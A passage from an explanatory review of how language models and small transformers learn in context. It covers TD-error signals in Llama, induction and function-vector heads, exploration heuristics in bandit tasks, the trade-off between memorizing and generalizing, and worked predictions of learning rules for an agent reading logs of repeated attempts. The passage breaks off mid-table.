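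A better experiment would use the sign of the error. Researchers could raise the latent just after a particular action and check whether Llama later chooses that action more often, then lower it and check for the opposite. Demircan and colleagues report that their interventions made Llama worse at the task, which is a less specific effect. Their control latents are also a weak comparison. They chose the latents with the lowest correlation with the TD error, which may include some that were hardly ever active, and switching those off would do little. For each task, they used different SAEs and found the TD latents in different blocks, so it is unclear whether Llama has one TD mechanism or several unrelated signals.

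An error signal can also be present without affecting behavior. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied how language models adapt to the sentence structures that different verbs favor. They extracted *steering vectors*, internal vectors that can shift a model's behavior, and found error signals in them that could have driven this adaptation. But the model didn't use these signals when generating text, whereas Llama's TD latents did affect its behavior.

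SAEs may miss part of what a model learns from its context. *Priors in Time* (2025) tested them on a similar graph task and found that they only partly captured the graph's shape, while a method designed for information that builds up over a sequence captured it clearly. The moderate correlations in Llama could therefore reflect the limits of SAEs as well as a real difference between Llama and a TD learner.

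### Other language models

Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, two other open models from 2024. Both had latents that correlated with values and TD errors about as strongly as Llama's, and both learned the grid and graph tasks. They were worse than Llama at the two-choice game, and Q-learning fit their choices less well. The paper shows no results from switching off latents in either model, so the causal evidence comes from Llama alone. A brief search found no independent replication and no replication in a newer model.

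The closest recent work is about a different kind of reward. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) studied models, mainly versions of Qwen-2.5, as they solved math problems. They defined the value of a partial solution as the probability that the model would go on to reach the right answer, and estimated it by having the model finish the solution many times. They used the change in this value from one paragraph to the next as the TD error.

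Fewer than 1% of the numbers in a layer's hidden state were enough to predict value, and a similarly small set could predict the larger TD errors. Xu and colleagues call the second set "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that respond to unexpected reward. In one example, a dopamine neuron's activation peaked when the model found a key step, and in another example, one dipped when the model made a logical mistake. Signals like these could be useful for monitoring. When Xu and colleagues used them to pick the best of four candidate paragraphs at each step, average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, versus 66.1% for random picks.

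Xu and colleagues also set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on math problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3% on average across four layers, while zeroing random neurons hardly changed it. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, and removing those could lower accuracy for other reasons. The prompts contained no rewards to learn from, so the experiments show that newer models track their own chances of success, but not that they use TD errors to learn from runtime feedback.

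## How much of in-context learning is simpler heuristics?

Copying accounts for much of the in-context learning in the smallest language models. In models with more than about a billion parameters, few-shot accuracy (accuracy on a task that the prompt demonstrates with a few examples) depends more on attention heads that carry a compact description of the task. When the prompt contains rewards, language models often seem to follow cruder rules, such as sticking with the first option that looks good. But a competent learner with strong prior expectations would sometimes make the same choices, so the choices don't prove that the models are following such rules.

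### Copying what followed last time

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If a log already contains "connection refused", these heads make "refused" more likely after the next "connection".

To find induction heads, researchers give a model a list of random tokens twice in a row. At each token in the second copy, they measure how much of a head's attention goes to the token that followed it in the first copy. Because the tokens are random, a head will score well only if it matches the current token to its earlier occurrence and attends to the token after that.

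Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might be the main source of in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models with attention but no MLPs, nearly all of this improvement came from induction heads. They called the evidence for models with MLPs only suggestive.

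Even simple copying can depend on more than induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head clearly damaged copying in three small models but had little effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did about as much damage or more.

### Carrying the task in a vector

A model can't translate *chien* as *dog* by copying if *dog* isn't in the prompt. For such tasks, Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently found that the model builds a vector that represents the task, called a function vector or task vector.

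Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, looked for the heads that produce it as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, and average each head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in other prompts for that task, so that *maison* might go with *cat* and the examples no longer teach anything.
3. Insert one head's average output while the model reads a shuffled prompt, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

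The heads that raise it most are the function vector heads. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the top 2%. In most of the models they studied, adding this vector a third of the way through the network recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) suggests that the vector can represent a mixture of tasks as well as a single task, so the model may do more than recognize a familiar task and retrieve the routine for it. In the experiments, each task had its own vector, and the researchers moved the model's internal state to randomly chosen points between these vectors. The model's predictions moved toward the matching weighted average of the tasks' predictions. In one experiment, the KL divergence between the model's predictions and that average, which is zero when they are identical,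 fell from 0.23 to 0.06.

The Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues requires this kind of averaging over tasks. The experiment shows that the mixture controls the predictions, but not that the model sets the mixture by Bayes' rule. A "task vector" account and a Bayesian account could therefore both describe the same network.

### Removing the heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled 1% to 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average output, then tested the model on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt.

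Disabling function vector heads did more damage than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads also did more damage than disabling random ones, but this overstated their importance because heads that scored high in one role tended to score fairly high in the other, even though few ranked in the top 2% for both. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function vector heads and disabled only the remaining induction heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well as when random heads were disabled. Disabling function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused large losses. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

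They also explain why earlier work suggested the opposite. In models with at least 345 million parameters, induction heads had more effect than function vector heads on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares predictions early and late in a text. Ordinary text repeats itself a lot, so a model can do well on that measure by copying.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) gives the best evidence that in-context learning relies on induction heads. Removing a few of these heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%. Blocking only the heads' attention from each token to the one that followed its earlier match lowered performance at least as much as removing the heads entirely. This makes it less likely that performance fell because the heads also do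 something else, though a head with two roles might use the same attention for both.

These results can't easily be turned into a percentage for each mechanism, because the heads don't contribute independently. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found that some candidate function vector heads support the right answer while others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across three Pythia models (a family of open research models) and two kinds of rule. Removing a mix of both types could therefore have little effect even if every head removed mattered.

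### Training a model not to copy

Induction heads might be necessary during training, even if a finished model can work without them. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads started as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. They speculate that learning to copy helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism.

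Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by making copying less useful in training. They trained one model with a billion parameters normally. They trained another of the same size on the same text, but ignored the loss wherever a pair of tokens repeated an earlier pair (31.7% of positions). After 5,000 steps, the normal model predicted repeated random tokens with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the other. A third model, for which they ignored the loss at the same number of randomly chosen positions, reached 93.5%.

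They then gave the first two models five examples of each of 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital. The normal model averaged 20.6% and the copy-suppressed model 19.5%. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, the normal model fell to 15.1% and the copy-suppressed model rose to 22.1%. This suggests that about a quarter of the normal model's original score came from having the answer in the prompt.

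That figure probably exaggerates the role of blind copying. On sentiment classification, the normal model fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. But if the only labels are "positive" and "negative", excluding the right label means all five examples have the wrong one, so any sensible learner would predict the wrong label too. The four vocabulary and grammar tasks, such as forming plurals, are a cleaner test because their answers rarely repeat. On these, the copy-suppressed model averaged 39.8% and the normal model 30.3%, and excluding shared answers made almost no difference.

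Models therefore don't need to learn to copy well before they can do this kind of few-shot learning, at least at this size. The copy-suppressed model still developed function vector heads and depended on them. But it retained some weaker copying heads, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out the stepping-stone idea. The copy-suppressed model also did much worse when the answer was in the prompt. It correctly picked the first of three listed items 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the normal model.

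Copying can also fade in ordinary training. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) followed a set of heads that favored copying in OLMo-2-7B, an open model. Their direct contribution to the output peaked at 0.71 nats (about a factor of two in probability) after 9 billion training tokens and was below 0.10 nats by 336 billion.

### Simple rules for learning from reward

Win-stay, lose-shift is one of the simplest rules for learning from reward. The agent repeats its last choice if it was rewarded and switches if it wasn't. Suppose one option gives a reward 80% of the time and another 40%. The agent leaves the better option after 20% of tries and the worse one after 60%, so in the long run it picks the better one three times out of four. It gets a reward 70% of the time, compared with 60% for random choices, but it never improves beyond that because it remembers only the last result.

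A greedy agent keeps an average payoff for each option and always picks the option with the highest average. It can get stuck on a worse option even when its averages accurately summarize what it has seen. If it tries each option once and only the worse one pays off, the better option's average is 0 and the worse option's is 1. Because the worse option has paid off once, its average can never fall back to 0, so the agent never returns to the better one. This happens in 8% of runs that start by trying each option once.

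*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) found similar behavior in early language models. In most setups, many runs ended in a "suffix failure", where the model never chose the best option again after some early round. A greedy rule could explain these failures, but not the opposite failure in some GPT-4 setups, where the model kept choosing all the options at similar rates over 200 rounds.

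*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 did significantly better when the prompt told them to find out which option was best than when it told them to choose the best one. GPT-4 matched standard algorithms when two options' success rates differed by at least 0.4, but struggled when they differed by 0.2. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as much data, so a model that stops exploring early will do worst when the success rates are close.

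### Greedy after training

Developers can train a language model on bandits, but the training may reinforce greed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandit problems lasting 50 rounds, then tested them for 300. The prompt listed how often the model had chosen each option and the average reward so far. In one method, the model learned from worked examples of UCB, the algorithm that adds a bonus to less-tried options. In another, reinforcement learning rewarded it for making the choice that UCB would have made. These are the results for the 7B model over 64 runs with five options:

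| Agent | Chose the best option | Chose the highest average so far | Never chose the best option after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 71.7% | 98.3% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 78.5% | 85.2% | 0% |
| UCB | 80.6% | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Qwen before bandit training | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0% |
| Qwen trained on UCB examples | 81.3% | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen rewarded for matching UCB | 85.7% | 97.0% | 9.4% |

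The last model chose the best option more often than its teacher, UCB, but also abandoned it in more runs (six against three). That difference could be luck, but the model's written reasoning gives a more specific reason to expect the problem. UCB's bonus for an option is C√(log t / N), where t is the round, N is the number of times the agent has chosen the option, and C is a constant. The model nearly always wrote C√(log(N + 1) / N) instead.

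With C = 0.5, the UCB bonus for an option that the agent has tried twice grows from 0.61 in round 20 to 0.84 in round 300, so the agent eventually tries it again. In the model's altered formula, the bonus stays at 0.37. The model's choices matched this formula better than the real one, so the formula it stated did reflect how it chose. However, it often got the arithmetic wrong, and when it departed from the formula, it picked the option with the highest average more than 86% of the time. Its method is somewhere between an algorithm and a heuristic, since it resembles UCB but lacks the growing bonus that guarantees continued exploration.

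### When the names of the options matter

Unlike a standard bandit algorithm, a language model may be influenced by the names of its options. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three models choose among options that each paid a fixed 75, 50 or 25 points. The labels were random strings, rankings such as "Highest" and "Lowest", or descriptions that suggested which option was best. Sometimes the researchers swapped the labels of the best and worst options. The table shows regret in a clothing recommendation task, where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst.

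| Model | Random strings | Honest rankings | Swapped rankings | Swapped descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

UCB scored 0.15. An agent that picked an option at random and stayed with it would average 0.50, so OLMo's 0.47 suggests it barely explored even when the labels meant nothing. With swapped rankings, OLMo chose the worst option every time. These are averages of only ten runs, but the largest effects are unlikely to be due to chance.

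Austin and colleagues treat any influence of the labels as a departure from reward-driven choice. For a Bayesian learner, though, a label can be evidence. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that the label "Highest" is honest. Trying another option loses some reward once if the label is honest, but if it isn't, the agent could gain the same amount in every remaining round. The trial is worthwhile only if more than 19 rounds remain, because 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. A strong prior can therefore justify ignoring the alternatives in a short task, but in a long one the agent would have to be almost certain.

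Changing the prior is one way to test this explanation. When Austin and colleagues warned the models that labels might be misleading, exploration tended to rise slightly. Adding an instruction to explore raised it much more. A Bayesian learner that believed the warning should not have needed the extra instruction, but the models may have given the warning little weight.

Models also explored more when the options had negative rewards (−25, −50 and −75 points). In a separate test, the researchers forced the first choice, set its reward between −2 and 2, and checked whether the model switched on the next turn. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch when the reward was negative. Gemini showed the effect in only one setting.

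This looks like lose-shift, but a greedy agent that valued untried options at zero would also leave an option that gave a reward of −1 and stay with one that gave 1. The two rules lead to different choices once the agent has tried every option. With rewards of −25, −50 and −75, the greedy agent would settle on −25, while a lose-shift agent would keep switching.

### Learning more from good news

An agent may also choose badly because its estimates are inaccurate. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, tested language models on three learning tasks from cognitive psychology. The models learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones. The pattern reversed for the outcomes of options they hadn't chosen, and disappeared when the task didn't present outcomes as results of the model's own choices.

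The effect on an agent's estimates can be large. Suppose an option gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the agent corrects its estimate by 30% of each positive error but only 10% of each negative one. The estimate will hover around 0.75 instead of 0.5. If the rates are reversed for an identical option the agent didn't choose, its estimate for that option will hover around 0.25. The agent will then prefer whichever option it happened to choose, and an observer could mistake this for a reluctance to explore.

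Schubert and colleagues saw similar asymmetric updating in idealized agents they trained by reinforcement learning across many tasks. The asymmetry may therefore be a useful strategy in some environments rather than a bias, and finding it in a language model doesn't show that the model lacks a real learning algorithm.

### Failing to estimate or failing to explore

A model can score low on a bandit task because it estimates rewards badly or because it explores badly. Chen et al. and Austin et al. partly separate these causes by putting each option's average reward in the prompt. If the model still never tries an alternative, miscalculated averages can't be the reason. It could still be wrong about what an untried option is worth, which is also a kind of estimation error.

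*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates the two more cleanly. In its game, each of four buttons shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player names the biased button, and only this answer counts.

Because the presses earn nothing, the researchers could calculate how often a perfect reasoner would have found the button from the evidence a player had collected. The difference between that rate and the best possible score, 67.8%, is the loss from poor sampling. The player's own score may be lower still, and that further drop is the loss from poor inference. People lost 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference, while language models that wrote out extended reasoning lost 5.1 through sampling and 2.9 through inference.

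Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the inference loss by 10.9 points but the sampling loss by only 3.0. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose which buttons to press almost regardless of what it had seen. So these models have more trouble deciding what evidence to gather than interpreting it.

The best strategy in this game is the greedy one of pressing whichever available button currently seems most likely to be biased. The models followed this strategy less closely than people did, so greed isn't the problem here. Guiomar and colleagues also measured how often players pressed the same button again regardless of the color it had shown. This tendency was strongest in several of the weaker models. It is even simpler than win-stay, lose-shift, because the agent stays whether or not it has won.

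## What decides which algorithm a transformer uses?

Transformers with the same design can run different algorithms. In small networks, the algorithm depends on the number of tasks in the training data, the length of training, the size of the network, and sometimes its random starting weights. The prompt can also matter. Akyürek and colleagues found that the best-matching regression method changed with the network's depth and the noise in the labels. Researchers can control these conditions in an experiment, but most are unknown for the most capable language models.

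### Recognizing a task or working it out

Garg and colleagues gave their regression network new weights to infer in every training prompt. For *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, by contrast, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew a fixed list of tasks and reused it throughout training. Each task was a set of 8 weights, and each prompt gave up to 16 noisy examples of one task. They trained networks on lists of different lengths, up to about a million tasks, and compared each network with two ideal predictors.

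The memorizing predictor assumes that the task must be on the list. It averages the listed weights, counting each set according to how well it fits the examples:

ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of task i on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which allows for any weights drawn from a bell curve.

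Suppose the list contains only w = 1 and w = 4, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt holds (1, 2) and (2, 4). The right weight, 2, isn't on the list. The squared errors are 5 for w = 1 and 20 for w = 4, so the memorizing predictor assigns nearly all the probability to w = 1 and predicts 3 for an input of 3. Ridge regression estimates 10/5.25, or about 1.90, and predicts 5.71, close to the correct 6. More examples of the same task would only increase the probability that the memorizing predictor assigns to the wrong weight.

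No predictor can beat the memorizing one on the listed tasks, so ideal training would produce it. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks matched it and failed on new tasks. With longer lists, the networks moved toward ridge regression and began to solve new tasks, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

Raventós and colleagues found a threshold in the number of training tasks by training on more prompts per task. The extra training moved the network away from ridge regression when there were 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, but closer to it when there were 32,768 or more. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights per task doubled, so it grew slowly compared with the space of possible tasks.

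The number of tasks is only one measure of task diversity. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that some papers count tasks within one family, such as linear regression, while others count families. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) add a third measure, how much of the space of tasks the training set covers. They trained networks on linear tasks drawn from a cap on a sphere and tested them on tasks from the opposite side. The networks succeeded only when the cap extended about 120 degrees or more from its center. Training on many similar tasks may therefore not prepare a network for very different ones.

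### Four algorithms in one network

In regression, a transformer can use two main predictors. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, found four in transformers trained on Markov chains. A Markov chain moves at random among a set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The researchers trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from a fixed list of 4 to 2,048 chains, each with 10 states.

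| | Counts how often each state appears | Counts which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for a matching training chain | Unigram retrieval | Bigram retrieval |
| Estimates from the prompt alone | Unigram inference | Bigram inference |

On the sequence A B A B A B, unigram inference gives A and B equal chances of coming next. Bigram inference favors A, because A has followed every earlier B. The two retrieval methods use the same counts to find training chains that fit the sequence, then predict using those chains' probabilities.

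Park and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the four algorithms to each network's predictions, and the fit was nearly perfect. When they added four arbitrary predictors, those got almost no weight, which suggests the fit wasn't just a result of having enough options.

The mix changed during training. With 64 chains, the network began with unigram inference, switched to bigram inference, and after about 1,000 steps drifted toward bigram retrieval. This drift lowered its error on the training chains but raised it on new ones, so a developer watching only the training loss would have seen steady improvement. In one test, where the prompt repeated 0, 1, 2, the network continued the pattern perfectly while it relied on bigram inference. Its accuracy fell to one in three after it shifted to retrieval, because it then followed the most similar training chain.

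Design choices affected which algorithm the network used. Making its internal vectors four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for bigram inference from 64 to 1,024, presumably because a larger network can memorize more. Changing how positions were encoded raised it from 64 to 256. When each token included the latest transition as well as the current state, unigram retrieval disappeared.

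The effect of network size depends on what the experimenter holds constant. Kirsch and colleagues reported that larger networks were better at learning new tasks in context. Park and colleagues got a similar result when every network trained for the same number of steps, but the opposite when every network used the same amount of computation.

Prompt length also mattered. A network trained for long enough on 32 chains relied on bigram retrieval in short prompts and blended it with unigram inference as prompts grew longer. Its error rose and then fell with more context, so a test at one prompt length could have misled researchers about its behavior at another.

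### Predicting which algorithm wins

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict the mix of memorizing and generalizing from a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The memorizing predictor fits the training data a little better than the generalizing one, but it is much more complex because it has to store every task. If training favors simple solutions at first and gives more weight to accuracy as evidence accumulates, a network should generalize early and memorize later.

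For a network trained for N steps on D tasks, their formula is

η = γ N¹⁻ᵅ ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)ᵝ

prediction = s(η) · M + (1 − s(η)) · G

M and G are the predictions of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. The last term of the first line is log 2 · (K_Mᵝ − K_Gᵝ), where K is the length of the shortest program that implements a predictor. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the researchers estimated it by compressing the code and data for each predictor and taking the smallest file size. The function s(η) = 1/(1 + exp(−η)) turns the balance η into a proportion between 0 and 1. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the outputs of trained networks.

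To see how it behaves, take α = 0.5, γ = 1, an accuracy advantage of 0.01 and a complexity penalty of 5:

| Training steps | η | Weight on memorizing |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | −3 | 5% |
| 160,000 | −1 | 27% |
| 250,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 360,000 | 1 | 73% |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 99% |

If more tasks doubled the penalty and left the accuracy advantage unchanged, the halfway point would move from 250,000 steps to a million.

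Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification and a game of guessing the next ball from an urn. It closely matched the networks' predictions across many combinations of task count and training time, including ones they hadn't used for fitting, with an average R² of 0.97 in regression. The formula also implies that behavior changes fastest near the halfway point, and that the time to reach that point grows faster than the number of tasks. Both held in the urn game, although the last two measured times departed from the predicted curve. Networks with wider MLPs memorized more, and a smaller β in the formula accounted for this.

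This is impressive for a formula with three fitted numbers, but the researchers already knew the two candidate predictors and could calculate their losses. They fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks. In three of the classification conditions, they also had to multiply the generalizing predictor's code size by five to get a good fit.

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the useful question is under which assumptions a network is Bayesian. Raventós and colleagues call the generalizing networks non-Bayesian because they depart from the best predictor for the training tasks. But these networks approximate ridge regression, which is also Bayesian, with a broader prior.

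### Does generalization last?

Raventós and colleagues concluded that a network above the threshold keeps approaching ridge regression no matter how long it trains. When they trained the smaller network four times as long, the threshold didn't move. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this conclusion. In their own regression networks, predictions above the threshold moved closer to both ideal predictors, but faster toward the memorizing one. They expect such networks to memorize eventually, though it could take a very long time.

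Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a way to reconcile the two views. Working with Markov chains again, they found evidence for two thresholds:

- Below about 94 chains, the network memorized before it could learn bigram inference.
- Between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, it learned bigram inference first and later switched to memorizing.
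- Above roughly 7,000, it should keep generalizing indefinitely.

The first threshold depends on which of two circuits the network learns faster. Bigram inference uses a version of the induction head that attends to every earlier occurrence of the current state and averages what came next. Memorizing uses what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, which encodes each pair of neighboring states, averages the results into a task vector, and decodes that vector into predictions. When the researchers moved the task vector from one chain's prompt into another's, the network's predictions followed the first chain.

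To test the race, they slowed the learning of the induction circuit without changing the network's design, and the threshold roughly doubled. Speeding up memorization, by giving the network the identity of each chain, raised the threshold about tenfold. With 94 chains, some runs learned bigram inference early and others never did, though they differed only in their random starting weights. Near a threshold, then, an observer couldn't determine which algorithm a particular network had learned, even from a complete description of the data and design.

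The second threshold seems to reflect how many chains the network can store and retrieve. Its value is less certain, because it comes from extrapolating how long generalization lasts, and a separate extrapolation gave about 5,000. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar sequence for an ideal learner that reads documents generated from a mixture of topics. With enough topics, the learner first relies on counts from the current document and later on its knowledge of the topics. The first stage lasts longer with more topics.

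Finding a task vector doesn't prove that a network is memorizing. In a simplified model, Gibson and colleagues showed that a task recognition head can also generalize, if the vector is large enough and the training chains are varied enough. The function vectors researchers have found in language models are therefore compatible with either memorization or generalization.

### Choosing a method from the prompt

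Training can also produce a network that selects among methods while processing a prompt. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers as Statisticians* that a single transformer can do this in at least two ways.

In the first, the network holds out some of the prompt's examples, runs several methods on the rest, and uses whichever best predicts the held-out ones. Suppose it fits each method to (1, 2) and (2, 4) and holds out (3, 6). Least squares gives w = 2 and correctly predicts 6, while ridge regression with a penalty of 5 gives w = 1 and predicts 3, so the network uses least squares. In the second, the network runs a quick test on the data before fitting anything. For example, it uses logistic regression, a standard classification method, if every label is 0 or 1, and linear regression otherwise.

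Bai and colleagues also trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with several noise levels. The ideal ridge penalty is 25 times as large when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 as when it has one of 0.1. The network came close to the best possible error at both levels, while networks trained at only one level did worse at the other. This evidence is only about the network's outputs, so the network may not use either of the mechanisms in the proof.

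Whether such a network runs several algorithms or one is partly a matter of description. The ideal Bayesian predictor for mixed noise levels, for example, is a single procedure that averages several ridge regressions in proportions that depend on the examples. Either way, an observer who knows which method the network used on one prompt can't predict what it will do on the next without also knowing the rule for choosing.

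### What would have to carry over

A finding from a regression or bandit model applies to a language model only if the conditions that selected the algorithm also hold there. In-context TD, for instance, emerged in the networks of Wang and colleagues only when the training tasks varied enough. For frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, the conditions stand roughly as follows:

| Condition | Effect in small networks | Known for frontier models? |
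|---|---|---|
| Number and range of training tasks | More variety favors generalizing | No, and there is no agreed way to count tasks in text |
| Amount of training per task | More training often favors memorizing | No, for the same reason |
| Model size | Larger networks often need more tasks before they generalize | Usually public for open models, but not for closed ones |
| Position encoding and tokens | Can move a threshold or remove an algorithm | Usually public for open models, but only partly for closed ones |
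| Prompt length and content | Can change the mix of algorithms | Yes, for anyone with the full log |

The first row is the biggest obstacle. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to sort the contents of a large text collection into tasks, or how to measure their diversity. Publishing the training data wouldn't solve this problem. A frontier model is also much larger than these networks and trained on far more varied data, and the known trends for size and variety point in opposite directions. Such a model could be above the threshold for some kinds of task and below it for others.

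The same uncertainty applies to further training. A coding agent trained by reinforcement learning in a few hundred environments might learn to recognize those environments rather than to learn from feedback in new ones. But the agent also has abilities from pretraining that the small networks lacked, so a developer can't use those networks' thresholds to work out how many environments would be enough.

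Park and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters on their Markov task. When the prompt contained only a sequence of digits from a new chain, the models' accuracy fell between that of unigram and bigram inference, and larger models did better. The 70-billion-parameter model improved substantially when the prompt explained that the sequence was Markovian, so performance can depend on a description of the task as well as on the data. Park and colleagues suggest finding out which algorithms the models use by breaking down Llama's predictions, as they did for their small networks.

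## What does each account predict when an agent receives the same feedback?

The accounts can disagree sharply. After four successes and four failures, one standard learning rule gives a 6% or 94% chance of another success, depending on the order of the outcomes, while another gives 50% regardless of order. But some of these rules become identical with the right settings, so an agent's behavior often doesn't show which one it uses.

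### Eight attempts

Suppose a coding agent reads a log of eight attempts at a shortcut, such as patching one function instead of tracing a bug to its source. In one version of the log, the shortcut works four times and then fails four times, and in the other the order is reversed. The log has to record someone else's attempts, because an agent following win-stay, lose-shift would have dropped the shortcut after its first failure.

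The alternative to the shortcut is a slower method that is known to work half the time. The predictions in this table follow from the formulas and aren't measurements of real agents:

| Account | After four successes | Successes, then failures | Failures, then successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior, fixed success rate | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Full-batch gradient descent, one step | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
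| Error correction, learning rate 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Posterior sampling | Uses it 97% of the time | Uses it 50% of the time | Uses it 50% of the time |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Uses it | Avoids it | Uses it |

The first three rows give the estimated chance that the shortcut works next time. The Bayesian estimate depends only on the number of successes and failures, so it is (4 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.5 in both orders. Gradient descent starts from 0.5 with a step size of 0.5. After eight attempts, the errors of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel, so its estimate stays at 0.5 however many steps it takes.

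The error-correction rule also starts at 0.5 but moves its estimate halfway toward each new outcome. Four successes raise the estimate to 0.97, and four failures then lower it to 0.48, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.06. The last outcome has half the weight in the final estimate, and the first has less than half a percent.

Unlike all of these accounts, copying predicts that the model becomes more likely to write the shortcut again whether or not it worked, because the log contains it eight times. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six small language models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) that chose among four possible tool calls. Recording a failed call and its error message raised the probability of repeating that call from 0.06 to 0.54.

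To separate copying from learning, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The effect was still 83% as large, so most of it came from having the call's text in the context. Copying got weaker as the models got larger, so the result may not hold for the much larger models behind most agents.

### When the reward comes later

Now suppose that applying the shortcut always earns 0 and that the tests run at the next step, earning 1 if they pass. Temporal difference (TD) learning and a myopic rule, which counts only the immediate reward, then give very different values to the shortcut. With a learning rate of 0.5, no discounting and all values starting at 0.5, the first version of the log produces these values:

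| Attempts so far | State before the tests (TD) | Shortcut (TD) | Shortcut (myopic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, all successes | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| 5, first failure | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The myopic value falls to almost zero in either order, because the shortcut itself is never rewarded. Under TD, the shortcut's value rises during the attempt that ends in the first failure. The agent updates that value when it reaches the next state, which still has a high value, before it learns that the tests failed. An observer who saw the agent favor the shortcut more after a failure might conclude that it had ignored the result. This lag depends on making one update per step. A network that passes over the log several times, like the multilayer TD networks, would have a shorter lag.

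Demircan and colleagues found that Q-learning, a form of TD, fit Llama's choices better than a myopic rule in a game with this structure. But an agent that planned with a map of the game would also learn to credit the first choice. To distinguish planning from TD, researchers could let the agent use the shortcut successfully four times, then start it in the later state and have the tests fail four times. A planner would immediately lower its value for the shortcut, while a TD learner would leave it at 0.84 until it tried the shortcut again.

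### Slow change, then fast

A Bayesian's response also depends on its prior. Suppose an agent considers only two possibilities, that the shortcut works 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and starts out 99.9% sure of the first. Each failure multiplies the odds of the second by nine. The predicted chance of success barely moves after one or two failures, then drops quickly:

| Failures in a row | Two-possibility Bayesian | Error correction, starting from 0.9 |
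|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
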